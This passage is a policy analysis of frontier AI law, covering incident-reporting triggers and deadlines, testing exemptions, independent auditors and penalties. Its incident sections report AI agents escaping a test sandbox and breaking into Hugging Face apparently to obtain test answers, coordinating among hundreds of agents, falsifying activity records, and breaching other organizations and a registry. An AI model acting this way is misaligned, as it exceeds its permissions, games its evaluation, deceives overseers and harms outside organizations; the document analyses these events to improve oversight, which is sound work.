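This objection is stronger for smaller teams. If safety researchers did all 2,000 hours of yearly work in the table, a team of 20 would lose about 5% of its time, and a team of five would lose 20%. In the first year, which includes the set-up work, the team of five would lose nearly half. That would be a serious loss for a small team, and it is a better reason for longer deadlines than the financial cost.

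However, researchers do not have to do most of the work. Lawyers can handle registration and redactions, and technical writers can draft reports from existing test records. If a quarter of the hours needed a safety researcher's judgment, the team of five would lose about 5% of its time in an ordinary year.

A binding duty can also enlarge the team, as Anthropic's scaling policy did. A manager asking for more testers is more likely to get them if the company can't lawfully release its model without their work. But Anthropic wrote its own policy and could choose requirements its researchers found useful, while a legislature might choose less useful ones.

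Hiring doesn't fully answer the objection either, because companies, auditors and governments all recruit from the same small group of experts. If a regulator hires a developer's best biologist, the government gains a capable inspector, but the developer's tests may get worse. More people will train for these jobs if the demand lasts, but that takes years. Until then, a law should require experts only for work that only they can do, such as judging whether a test was hard enough, and allow other staff to complete the paperwork.

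## Deciding which incidents must be reported, and how fast

The paperwork estimate above assumed that the hypothetical developer would file two incident reports a year, which would take 80 of its 2,000 hours of yearly paperwork. The actual number of reports depends on what a law counts as a critical safety incident. SB 53's definition is so narrow that California did not require a report in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems. A definition that included every time an agent broke a rule during testing could require thousands of reports.

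### What the reports are for

A report can warn others who may face the same danger. If an agent escapes through a flaw in software that several developers use, the other developers need to know within hours, but they don't need a full explanation. A law written for this purpose would require a report whenever the danger could continue or recur, even if nobody had been hurt yet. The findings at the start of California's SB 53 similarly justify timely reports as a way to keep public authorities informed of emerging risks.

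Reports also help officials enforce the law. A prosecutor needs evidence that a developer broke a rule or caused harm, but usually has months to collect it. A report two or three weeks after the incident is soon enough for this, as long as the developer keeps its records from the first day.

Regulators can also use reports to learn which safeguards fail. For that they need many comparable reports, including some on near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but didn't). The reports can arrive in batches every few months. The expert group that advised California in 2025 had this use in mind. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, it recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, in a system similar to those in aviation and health care.

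If companies expect to be fined for the incidents they report, they will read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly, and regulators will learn less. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that regulators could go further and protect companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do. Full protection would be too generous to a developer that had ignored earlier warnings. A law could instead bar officials from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other records.

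### Triggers and deadlines in five texts

| Text | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | Theft of model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act as amended (law, from January 2027) | Close to SB 53's | 72 hours |
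| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception much as in SB 53 | None in the sponsors' summary |
| EU AI Act (law) | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident involving a covered system, outside structured testing | 15 days |

The FRONTIER Act's four kinds of incident look like California's, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists theft of weights and loss of control without requiring an injury, so a report could arrive in time to warn others. The deception trigger is weak in both texts because the developer has to decide whether the deception "demonstrates" increased catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that any developer could judge this with confidence.

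The EU's definition of a serious incident has a different flaw. Legislators wrote it for finished AI systems with a specific purpose, then kept it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. It covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damaged only data might not count.

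The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice does the same, but neither document binds a court. For companies that sign it, the Code also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These limits suit a warning system better than those in SB 53, which allows 15 days for any incident that poses no imminent risk of death or serious injury, even a cyberattack that is still spreading.

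Most of these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, which would remove that advantage.

### Three sets of incidents from 2026

In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability internally, with the usual safety filters off. Its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21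 July.

In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April.

The table shows how each text would probably treat these events, assuming the RAISE Act and the bills had been in force.

| Text | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
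|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | No, according to the state | No, unless someone suffered an injury | No |
| RAISE Act as amended (law, from January 2027) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably, as loss of control | Possibly, as loss of control | Unclear |
| EU AI Act (law) | Probably, on the Commission's reading | Possibly, on the same reading | Possibly, on the same reading |
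| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Probably not | Only outside testing, and only for a covered system | Probably not |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the minimum for a catastrophe.

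A lawyer could still have argued that the deception trigger applied, because some agents had falsified records of their activity. SB 53 exempts deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED reads the exemption more broadly, to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. Even on the narrow reading, the state would have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company is decent evidence of that, but a developer that didn't want to report could find reasons to disagree.

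Anthropic's breaches are the hardest case for the FRONTIER Act. If a model attacks a real company because staff set up the test wrongly, it may have done just what they told it to. "Loss of control" could mean that the model evaded a limit, or only that the developer could not confine the model's effects. The second reading is better for a reporting duty, since the attacked company needs the same warning whether or not the model evaded a limit.

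OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but partly through an accident of timing. The AI Act covers models on the EU market, and it is unclear whether it applies to a purely internal model. An internal model did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If OpenAI had released Sol a month later, or if the internal model had acted alone, the company would have had a much better argument for not reporting the attack.

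European law did not always lead to a report either. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that unclear wording may be part of the reason.

### The exemption for testing

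The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it may not cover the Hugging Face attack. The bill leaves out the internal model, which OpenAI did not offer to others. It also exempts tests, including red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test.

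The sponsors could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, so the break-in happened outside it. That is a fair reading, but a company's lawyers would argue the opposite. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement would not settle the question, because the bill's revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, when a model released in July had earned nothing. The bill could cover the model only if the regulator treated it as a new version of an older system.

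Drafters had a good reason to exempt tests from reporting. Developers run tests to make models misbehave, and requiring a report every time a model did so would overwhelm the regulator and burden the most careful companies. But the exemption makes sense only if a test's effects stay inside the test, and in 2026 the agents of both OpenAI and Anthropic reached organizations that had never agreed to take part.

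A better clause would exempt an event only if the developer designed the test to produce it and its effects stayed inside the test environment. If an agent broke into a dummy server as instructed, the event would remain exempt. The clause would not exempt an event in which an agent reached the open internet, even if it did nothing there, or attacked a real company because an engineer had entered the wrong address. The same clause could replace the testing exemptions in the other American texts, and it would add almost no work for developers whose tests stay contained.

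### Early reports and complete ones

California may soon cut SB 53's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. After the attacks, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a wider list of reportable events covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September. The recommendations came out in November and included the shorter deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It was still only a proposal at the start of December, with legislators due back on the 7th.

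The shorter deadline would have made no difference in July. If OpenAI's duty to report had started on the day it disclosed the attack, a 48-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day limit on 5 August, both after the company had told the public. The state received no report because the attack did not meet the trigger for reporting, and changing only the deadline would not fix that.

Fast reporting matters when an attack is continuing or other companies share the flaw, but it makes reports less accurate. OpenAI's first account named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The public learned how many agents had taken part about five weeks later, from an outside investigation published in late August. OpenAI could not have written a complete report within 48 hours, and might not have been able to within 15 days. A strict deadline for a full account would push engineers to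 write up guesses while they were still containing the attack.

Drafters can avoid choosing between fast reports and complete ones by requiring reports in stages. A notice within 48 hours could cover what happened, whether it is continuing, and who outside the company might be affected. The developer could write this notice in a few hours and, if it acted in good faith, correct it later without penalty. An account of the causes could follow after 15 days, and a final report after the investigation. Reports should leave out the technical details of a flaw until it is fixed, because a government file of such details would attract thieves.

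SB 53 has no such sequence. A report must give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. Later amendments are optional, and the act doesn't authorize Cal OES to require a follow-up or a technical investigation. If the legislature shortened the deadline without requiring a second report, the state would learn of incidents sooner but know less about each one.

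A fast report is also of little use if the office can't pass it on. Cal OES may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it has no authority to share them with other developers exposed to the same danger. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting it send those developers confidential alerts. The alerts would add no paperwork for developers, and without them a 48-hour deadline would mostly just get reports filed sooner.

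### Rare reports and frequent ones

The Institute for Law & AI would define reportable incidents by events a developer can observe. Its list includes unauthorized access to unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, damage to critical infrastructure, and a model getting around its developer's controls. Developers would have to report each one whether or not harm followed. This definition is much clearer than asking whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

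But the item on controls could produce far too many reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a week, and an agent gets round a control in one task in 10,000, perhaps by editing a file it was told to leave alone. That makes 100 events a week, or 5,200 a year. At the cost estimate's 40 hours per report, the reports would take 208,000 hours a year, the full-time work of 100 people. If ten developers had the same record, the state would receive 1,000 reports a week, and its staff could easily overlook a serious one.

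A definition that is too narrow also makes the reporting system less useful. An office that receives one report every two years can't see patterns or train its staff, and when it receives none, it can't tell whether no incidents happened, nobody noticed them, or none met the definition.

A law could require a developer to file a separate report when an agent reaches a network or system it has no permission to use, when someone obtains model weights, or when a listed harm occurs. The developer would count smaller breaches of its controls by type and report the totals quarterly. In the example above, almost all of the 5,200 events would become a few lines in a table, and officials could still ask about a sudden rise in any one type.

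### What California has received

Cal OES runs a confidential portal for incident reports and periodic summaries of risk from internal use. Its web page introducing the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of the reports Cal OES has received. The law does not require a public summary until January 2027. CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request, and that the copies for legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets.

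Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the portal has received many reports since January 2026 or none. Several publicly known events didn't have to be reported. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Mission Local lists the breaches that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, and a case in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

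The summary due in January may not help much. It has to be anonymous, but so few companies train frontier models that an entry detailed enough to be useful would often identify the company. The state could at least publish the number of reports in each category every quarter, including zeros.

This is a poor result for a law whose supporters value it mainly as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of the choice between acting too early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which leaves the public exposed. The law is supposed to produce the facts needed to write better rules later. But in its first year, the most useful facts about AI agents came from voluntary disclosures, victims and the press. OpenAI also controlled what outside investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed to examine only the 18 days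 from 26 June to 13 July, and not to judge the company's safeguards or its response.

### Near misses and internal use

The events of May are the best argument for requiring companies to report near misses. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month, when the RubyGems and German incidents also happened. If a rule had required companies to report such events within 15 days, the state would have heard about anything OpenAI noticed in May by 15 June, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report might not have prevented the attack, because Cal OES had no power to make OpenAI change its tests. But the office could have asked whether OpenAI had found the cause, and there would have been a written record of the warning for OpenAI to answer for later.

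A wider duty can cover only near misses in which a model was acting by one of the listed routes to catastrophe, or in which someone gained access to its weights. This would respect the limit that a Cal OES spokesperson described to Mission Local, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The limit is sensible, since a laptop stolen from the sales department has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Critics can point out that an escape that harms nobody is far less serious than a catastrophe, but near misses of these kinds are rare enough to report and are the best available evidence of which catastrophes are foreseeable.

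A more serious worry is that companies would test less if each discovery led to a report. The exemption for contained tests removes most of that incentive, and confidentiality removes some of the rest. A company might still avoid the hardest tests or stop looking closely at its logs, so the reporting duty needs to be paired with the detection requirement.

The Institute for Law & AI would also require developers to report any other event they consider material to public safety, public health or national security. This requirement adds little, because the companies least willing to report will be the slowest to decide that an event is material, and proving what a company thought is harder than proving that an agent left its test environment.

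Internal models need the same coverage as released ones, because developers test their most capable systems before anyone outside can use them. SB 53's summaries of internal risk are a poor substitute for incident reports, because a developer that looks less closely will find less to report. The public can't check the summaries either, because amendments in 2025 removed the assessments from the public documents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The FRONTIER Act is better because it would require large developers to report catastrophic risk from internal use as well as incidents, but it also relies on the developer to recognise the risk.

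The 10^26 threshold leaves another gap, because SB 53 requires a report only if the incident involves a frontier model. Public data do not show whether the internal model in the Hugging Face attack took that much compute to train. The Institute for Law & AI would require frontier developers to report qualifying incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. This would not extend the rule to any new companies, and engineers would not have to calculate a model's training compute before deciding whether to report an incident.

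OpenAI has a stake in how such a rule turns out, but it has not defended the present one. In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards".

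## Using independent auditors

An incident report covers only what the developer noticed and considered reportable. An outside auditor can look for what the developer missed or left out. Auditing can mean checking whether a developer follows its own published framework (a compliance audit) or judging whether the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough (an adequacy assessment).

Suppose a developer's framework includes the rule from the earlier example, that two employees must approve every copy of a model's weights. A compliance auditor might pick 50 entries from the copying log and check each for two approvals. An assessor would ask whether an administrator could forge the second approval, or copy the weights without leaving a log entry.

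| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the developer follow its plan? | Is the plan good enough? |
| Evidence | Logs, approvals, samples of test records | The same records, plus new tests of the model and attacks on its safeguards |
| Skill | Ordinary auditing with some technical help | Expertise in biology, cybersecurity and model behavior |
| Access | Documents, staff and some systems | Unreleased models with filters off, internal tools, training records |
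| Likely dispute | What a sentence in the framework means | How likely a disaster is |

King compares the audit to a professor quickly checking that an essay answers the question, and the assessment to judging whether its arguments are sound. But auditors need specific promises even for the quick check, so a yearly audit gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks.

### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit

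The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires every large developer to hire a compliance auditor once a year. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that works with such specialists could qualify. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

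The developer must give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff. In a signed report, the auditor then states whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

To protect its secrets, the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove them from the building. The bill sets no limit on how strict these rules can be and doesn't require the auditor to disclose them. But such rules must be narrowly tailored in adequacy assessments, and the assessor must report any material limit on access. Applying both conditions to audits would add almost no burden.

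### Licensed assessors for the largest developers

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to carry out adequacy assessments. King traces the idea to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In these markets, the government sets the goals, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to reach them.

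The FRONTIER Act would work as follows:

1. The Under Secretary of Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules, including rules on conflicts of interest and sources of funding.
2. An applicant submits a plan. It covers the tests and methods the applicant would use, how it would correct deficiencies, how it would keep up with new technology, and who would do the work.
3. The Under Secretary grants a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on particular dangers.
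4. Each very large developer chooses and hires an IVO within a year of the first licence going to one with room for a client.
5. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to respond to its recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate.
6. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

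If the first licence took six months after the rules came out, the first report might not arrive until 30 months after enactment. The fourth step is also a problem because one IVO with room for one client would start the deadline for every very large developer. If there were four such developers, three might have no IVO to hire. An administration that disliked the law could also keep the duty from ever starting by licensing no IVOs. Congress could address both problems by requiring the Under Secretary to decide each application within a fixed time and by extending the deadline for any developer that can't find an IVO with room.

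An IVO loses its licence if its plan is misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence or if its methods become obsolete. It also loses the licence if a model it verified falls short of the bill's standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended corrections that the developer didn't adequately make. This gives an IVO good reason to look hard for problems, but also to recommend every correction it can think of. A developer that receives 60 recommendations may not know which are important, so the licensing rules could require IVOs to rank them.

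An IVO would have less power than a regulator in Hadfield and Clark's market. The bill requires the developer to describe what it will do about each report, but leaves the question of when corrections become compulsory to later regulations. Until then, an IVO could do little more than publish its criticism and refer the worst cases to the government.

### Whether an assessor could apply the standard

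The IVO has to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year. The table shows the expected yearly loss from two possible disasters, using the earlier value of $13 million per life, and whether the model would pass.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | It costs $1 trillion | It kills a million people ($13 trillion) |
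|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 billion, pass | $1.3 billion, pass |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion, pass | $13 billion, pass |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion, pass | $130 billion, fail |

The model passes even with a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, a risk that most people would probably reject. For the deadlier disaster, the result depends on whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 1,000. No existing test can settle that, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer could hire the one that would pass its model.

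The benefits are no easier to estimate. If a safer rival already offers most of the same services, the model might add only $2 billion in benefits instead of $20 billion, and it would fail in half the cases in the table. The bill doesn't specify which figure to use, or whether the developer's own profits count, although the public would bear most of the losses.

An assessor therefore can't apply the standard just by doing a calculation. In practice, the standard would be whatever methods the Under Secretary approved in each applicant's plan. The bill also lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments. These could require every IVO to consider the same disasters and count benefits the same way, so that they would disagree only about the evidence on a particular model.

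Specific claims are easier for an assessor to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. If a company claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, an evaluator can disprove this by finding one use that the monitoring misses. Apollo wrote the proposal for cases in which a model covertly works against its developer. It does such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in whether the proposal is adopted. The method doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, but it provides better evidence for that decision.

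### Illinois's audit and California's two laws

Illinois has the first American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the yearly audits begin in January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, describes the audit in nearly the same words as the FRONTIER Act. Its audit is broader in that the auditor also checks the developer's transparency reports and other disclosures. But it gives the auditor a weaker right of access, limited to "all materials reasonably necessary", while the FRONTIER Act also covers staff and systems.

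State officials may also learn little more than the public does. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the unredacted report, though the developer must keep a copy. If a company redacted the auditor's worst finding as a trade secret, officials would need some other legal power to read it. The law could let one named office inspect the full report on the company's premises.

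California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires AI developers to undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. The text also states that no developer has to hire an IVO.

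An audit under SB 813's standards can count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for one. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version, sponsored by Fathom, that would have created a state commission on AI safety standards. The enacted law doesn't create that commission, although some summaries still mention it.

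From January 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars anyone who hasn't registered with the state from selling or conducting an audit of compliance with California law on AI. Auditors can't review their own work, or take on a client if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the client in the previous 12 months. They must disclose in their reports what they couldn't check. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their profession's standards instead.

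An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, which is a reason to be lenient during it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that every covered developer hire at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Government and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. The review would go beyond a compliance audit, because the evaluator could report that a test was too easy. But the evaluator would not have to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risk, which makes the job more practical than an IVO's.

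Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September, when their chief executives pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Later that month, they and other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that testing only the finished model could not have caught it. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't check those procedures.

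In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gave them less access than OpenAI had pledged.

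| Text or pledge | Who must hire an outsider | What the outsider judges | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, audit (bill) | Large developers, every year | Compliance | Public, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Very large developers, with reports at least every six months | Adequacy | Federal officials in full, public with redactions |
| SB 315 (law) | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance | State and public, with redactions |
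| SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Nobody | Depends on the audit | The client, at least |
| Anthropic's framework (company proposal) | Covered developers | Quality of tests and risk reports | Public |
| Embedded evaluators (company pledges) | Nobody; companies volunteer | What the two sides agree | Depends on the agreement |

The pledges may give evaluators better access than any of the laws, but a company can withdraw a pledge. It can also limit the questions an evaluator investigates, as OpenAI did in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A law could require embedded access for the largest developers and let the evaluator decide what to examine within the listed catastrophic risks.

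### When the developer pays the auditor

Banks that issued mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Critics expect AI auditors to approve developers too easily as well, because each developer chooses and pays its auditor. King replies that competition will favor good independent verification organizations (IVOs), because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers may also want a lenient IVO, which can easily be fast and cheap.

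The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government is likely enough to discover poor work. Suppose an IVO has two clients that each pay $10 million a year. If a harsh report gives it a 30% chance of losing one of them, the expected loss is $3 million a year. If the government discovers that a report was too lenient, the IVO loses its licence and $20 million a year. Leniency is then more profitable if the chance of discovery is below 15%.

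The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. If a second IVO repeated one assessment in five and always noticed when the first had been too lenient, the chance of catching a lenient assessment would rise to 20%. Random checks would work better than waiting for an incident. Another option is for the Under Secretary to assign IVOs and pay them from a pool of developers' fees. No IVO would then lose a client by being strict, but developers could no longer reward better IVOs with more business.

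Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from claims over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the victim has to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, a firm with $20 million in revenue might not take the work, because it couldn't pay for a $1 billion disaster. Capping damages instead, perhaps at three years' fees, would protect the firm from ruin but still punish gross carelessness.

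An auditor's other business ties to a company can matter as much as the fee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria also call for evaluators independent of the company.

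The federal bill's ban on a "financial interest" clearly covers shares, but it might not cover a partnership like this one. California's AB 1405 is better because it also covers business relationships. Congress could use that wording for compliance auditors and in the licensing rules for IVOs.

### How many people and how much money

Compulsory frontier audits don't begin until 2028, so they have no established market price. At an assumed $300 an hour, the $500,000 fee in the earlier cost estimate would pay for about 1,600 hours, or four auditors for ten weeks. For comparison, the outside report on the Hugging Face attack came out about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part and covered only 18 days of events.

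If ten large developers each needed 1,600 hours of auditing, about eight people could do the work in a year. Accounting and security firms could supply most of them. Adequacy assessments need more people with rarer skills. A team of 15 at each of four very large developers would require 60 specialists. At $400 an hour for 2,000 hours a year per person, each team would cost $12 million a year, more than half of the $20 million assumed earlier for a very large developer's whole compliance program.

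Few organizations could supply such teams today. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR's team at Anthropic has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks.

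His objection is a good reason to narrow the first assessments, for instance to cyberattacks and internal use, rather than cover every danger superficially. The FRONTIER Act would also let an IVO subcontract specialized work, so a large firm could hold the licence and hire biologists from a nonprofit. The IVO would remain responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

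A delayed start gives the auditing field time to grow. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois has left about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. But models may become harder to check in the meantime. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

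It is better to start by auditing only the large developers. Auditing every frontier developer would spread the available experts more thinly, and under the FRONTIER Act smaller developers might have no framework to audit.

Registration fees could also keep small auditors out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records an estimate that running an earlier version of the program would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the state charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the registry. If 50 auditors split a cost of that size equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a nonprofit with a dozen staff might not be able to afford. Fees based on audit revenue would avoid this.

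### Secrets and paperwork

Auditors need to see information that a rival or a foreign government would pay for, and each extra person with access could leak it or become a target for hackers. Anthropic's approach is to let evaluators see sensitive material but publish only their evidence and conclusions. Reviewing documents on the company's premises reduces the risk further. The company should have to justify stricter limits, since it could use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing records.

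Secrecy rules can also conflict with record-keeping rules. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for ten years, while Illinois lets developers forbid auditors from copying or removing anything. If one audit served both states, the auditor might be unable to follow California's rule without breaking the developer's. A drafter could let auditors meet the ten-year requirement with sealed files that stay on the developer's premises.

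Access to staff does little for auditors if employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe it fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, the FRONTIER Act should bar retaliation against employees who give an auditor information within the scope of the audit.

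The last common objection is that auditors will check documents and not what happens in practice. If a framework requires a senior officer to review biology results, a signed form doesn't prove that the officer reviewed them. An auditor can learn more by choosing cases at random and following each one through the company's systems. If a safeguard fails in 10% of cases, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in 1% of cases, the chance is only 26%, and the auditor needs a sample of about 300 to be 95% sure of finding one.

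Automated checks of the logs could make a sample of 300 cases affordable, but only if the auditor can use the developer's systems. Illinois could amend its law before 2028 to give auditors an explicit right to use those systems and to interview staff. The law could also require auditors to choose their own samples, because a developer that picked the 300 cases could leave out the ones where the safeguard had failed.

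## Setting penalties and the power to stop a model

An auditor can report that a developer broke its own rules, but the developer loses little by breaking them unless a court or regulator can punish it. A company that cares only about money will comply if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what it would gain from the violation. For example, if a violation gains a company $10 million and the state punishes one such violation in five, the fine has to exceed $50 million.

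Fines can also do harm if they punish honest mistakes or make companies afraid to report problems. Some dangers are too urgent for fines, so several bills would let the government stop a model.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a company that earns $40 billion a year skips one quarterly summary of internal risks. Under the earlier cost assumptions, this would save it 100 hours of work, or $15,000. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million, and the maximum fine is enough to deter the company if its chance of paying it is above 1.5%.

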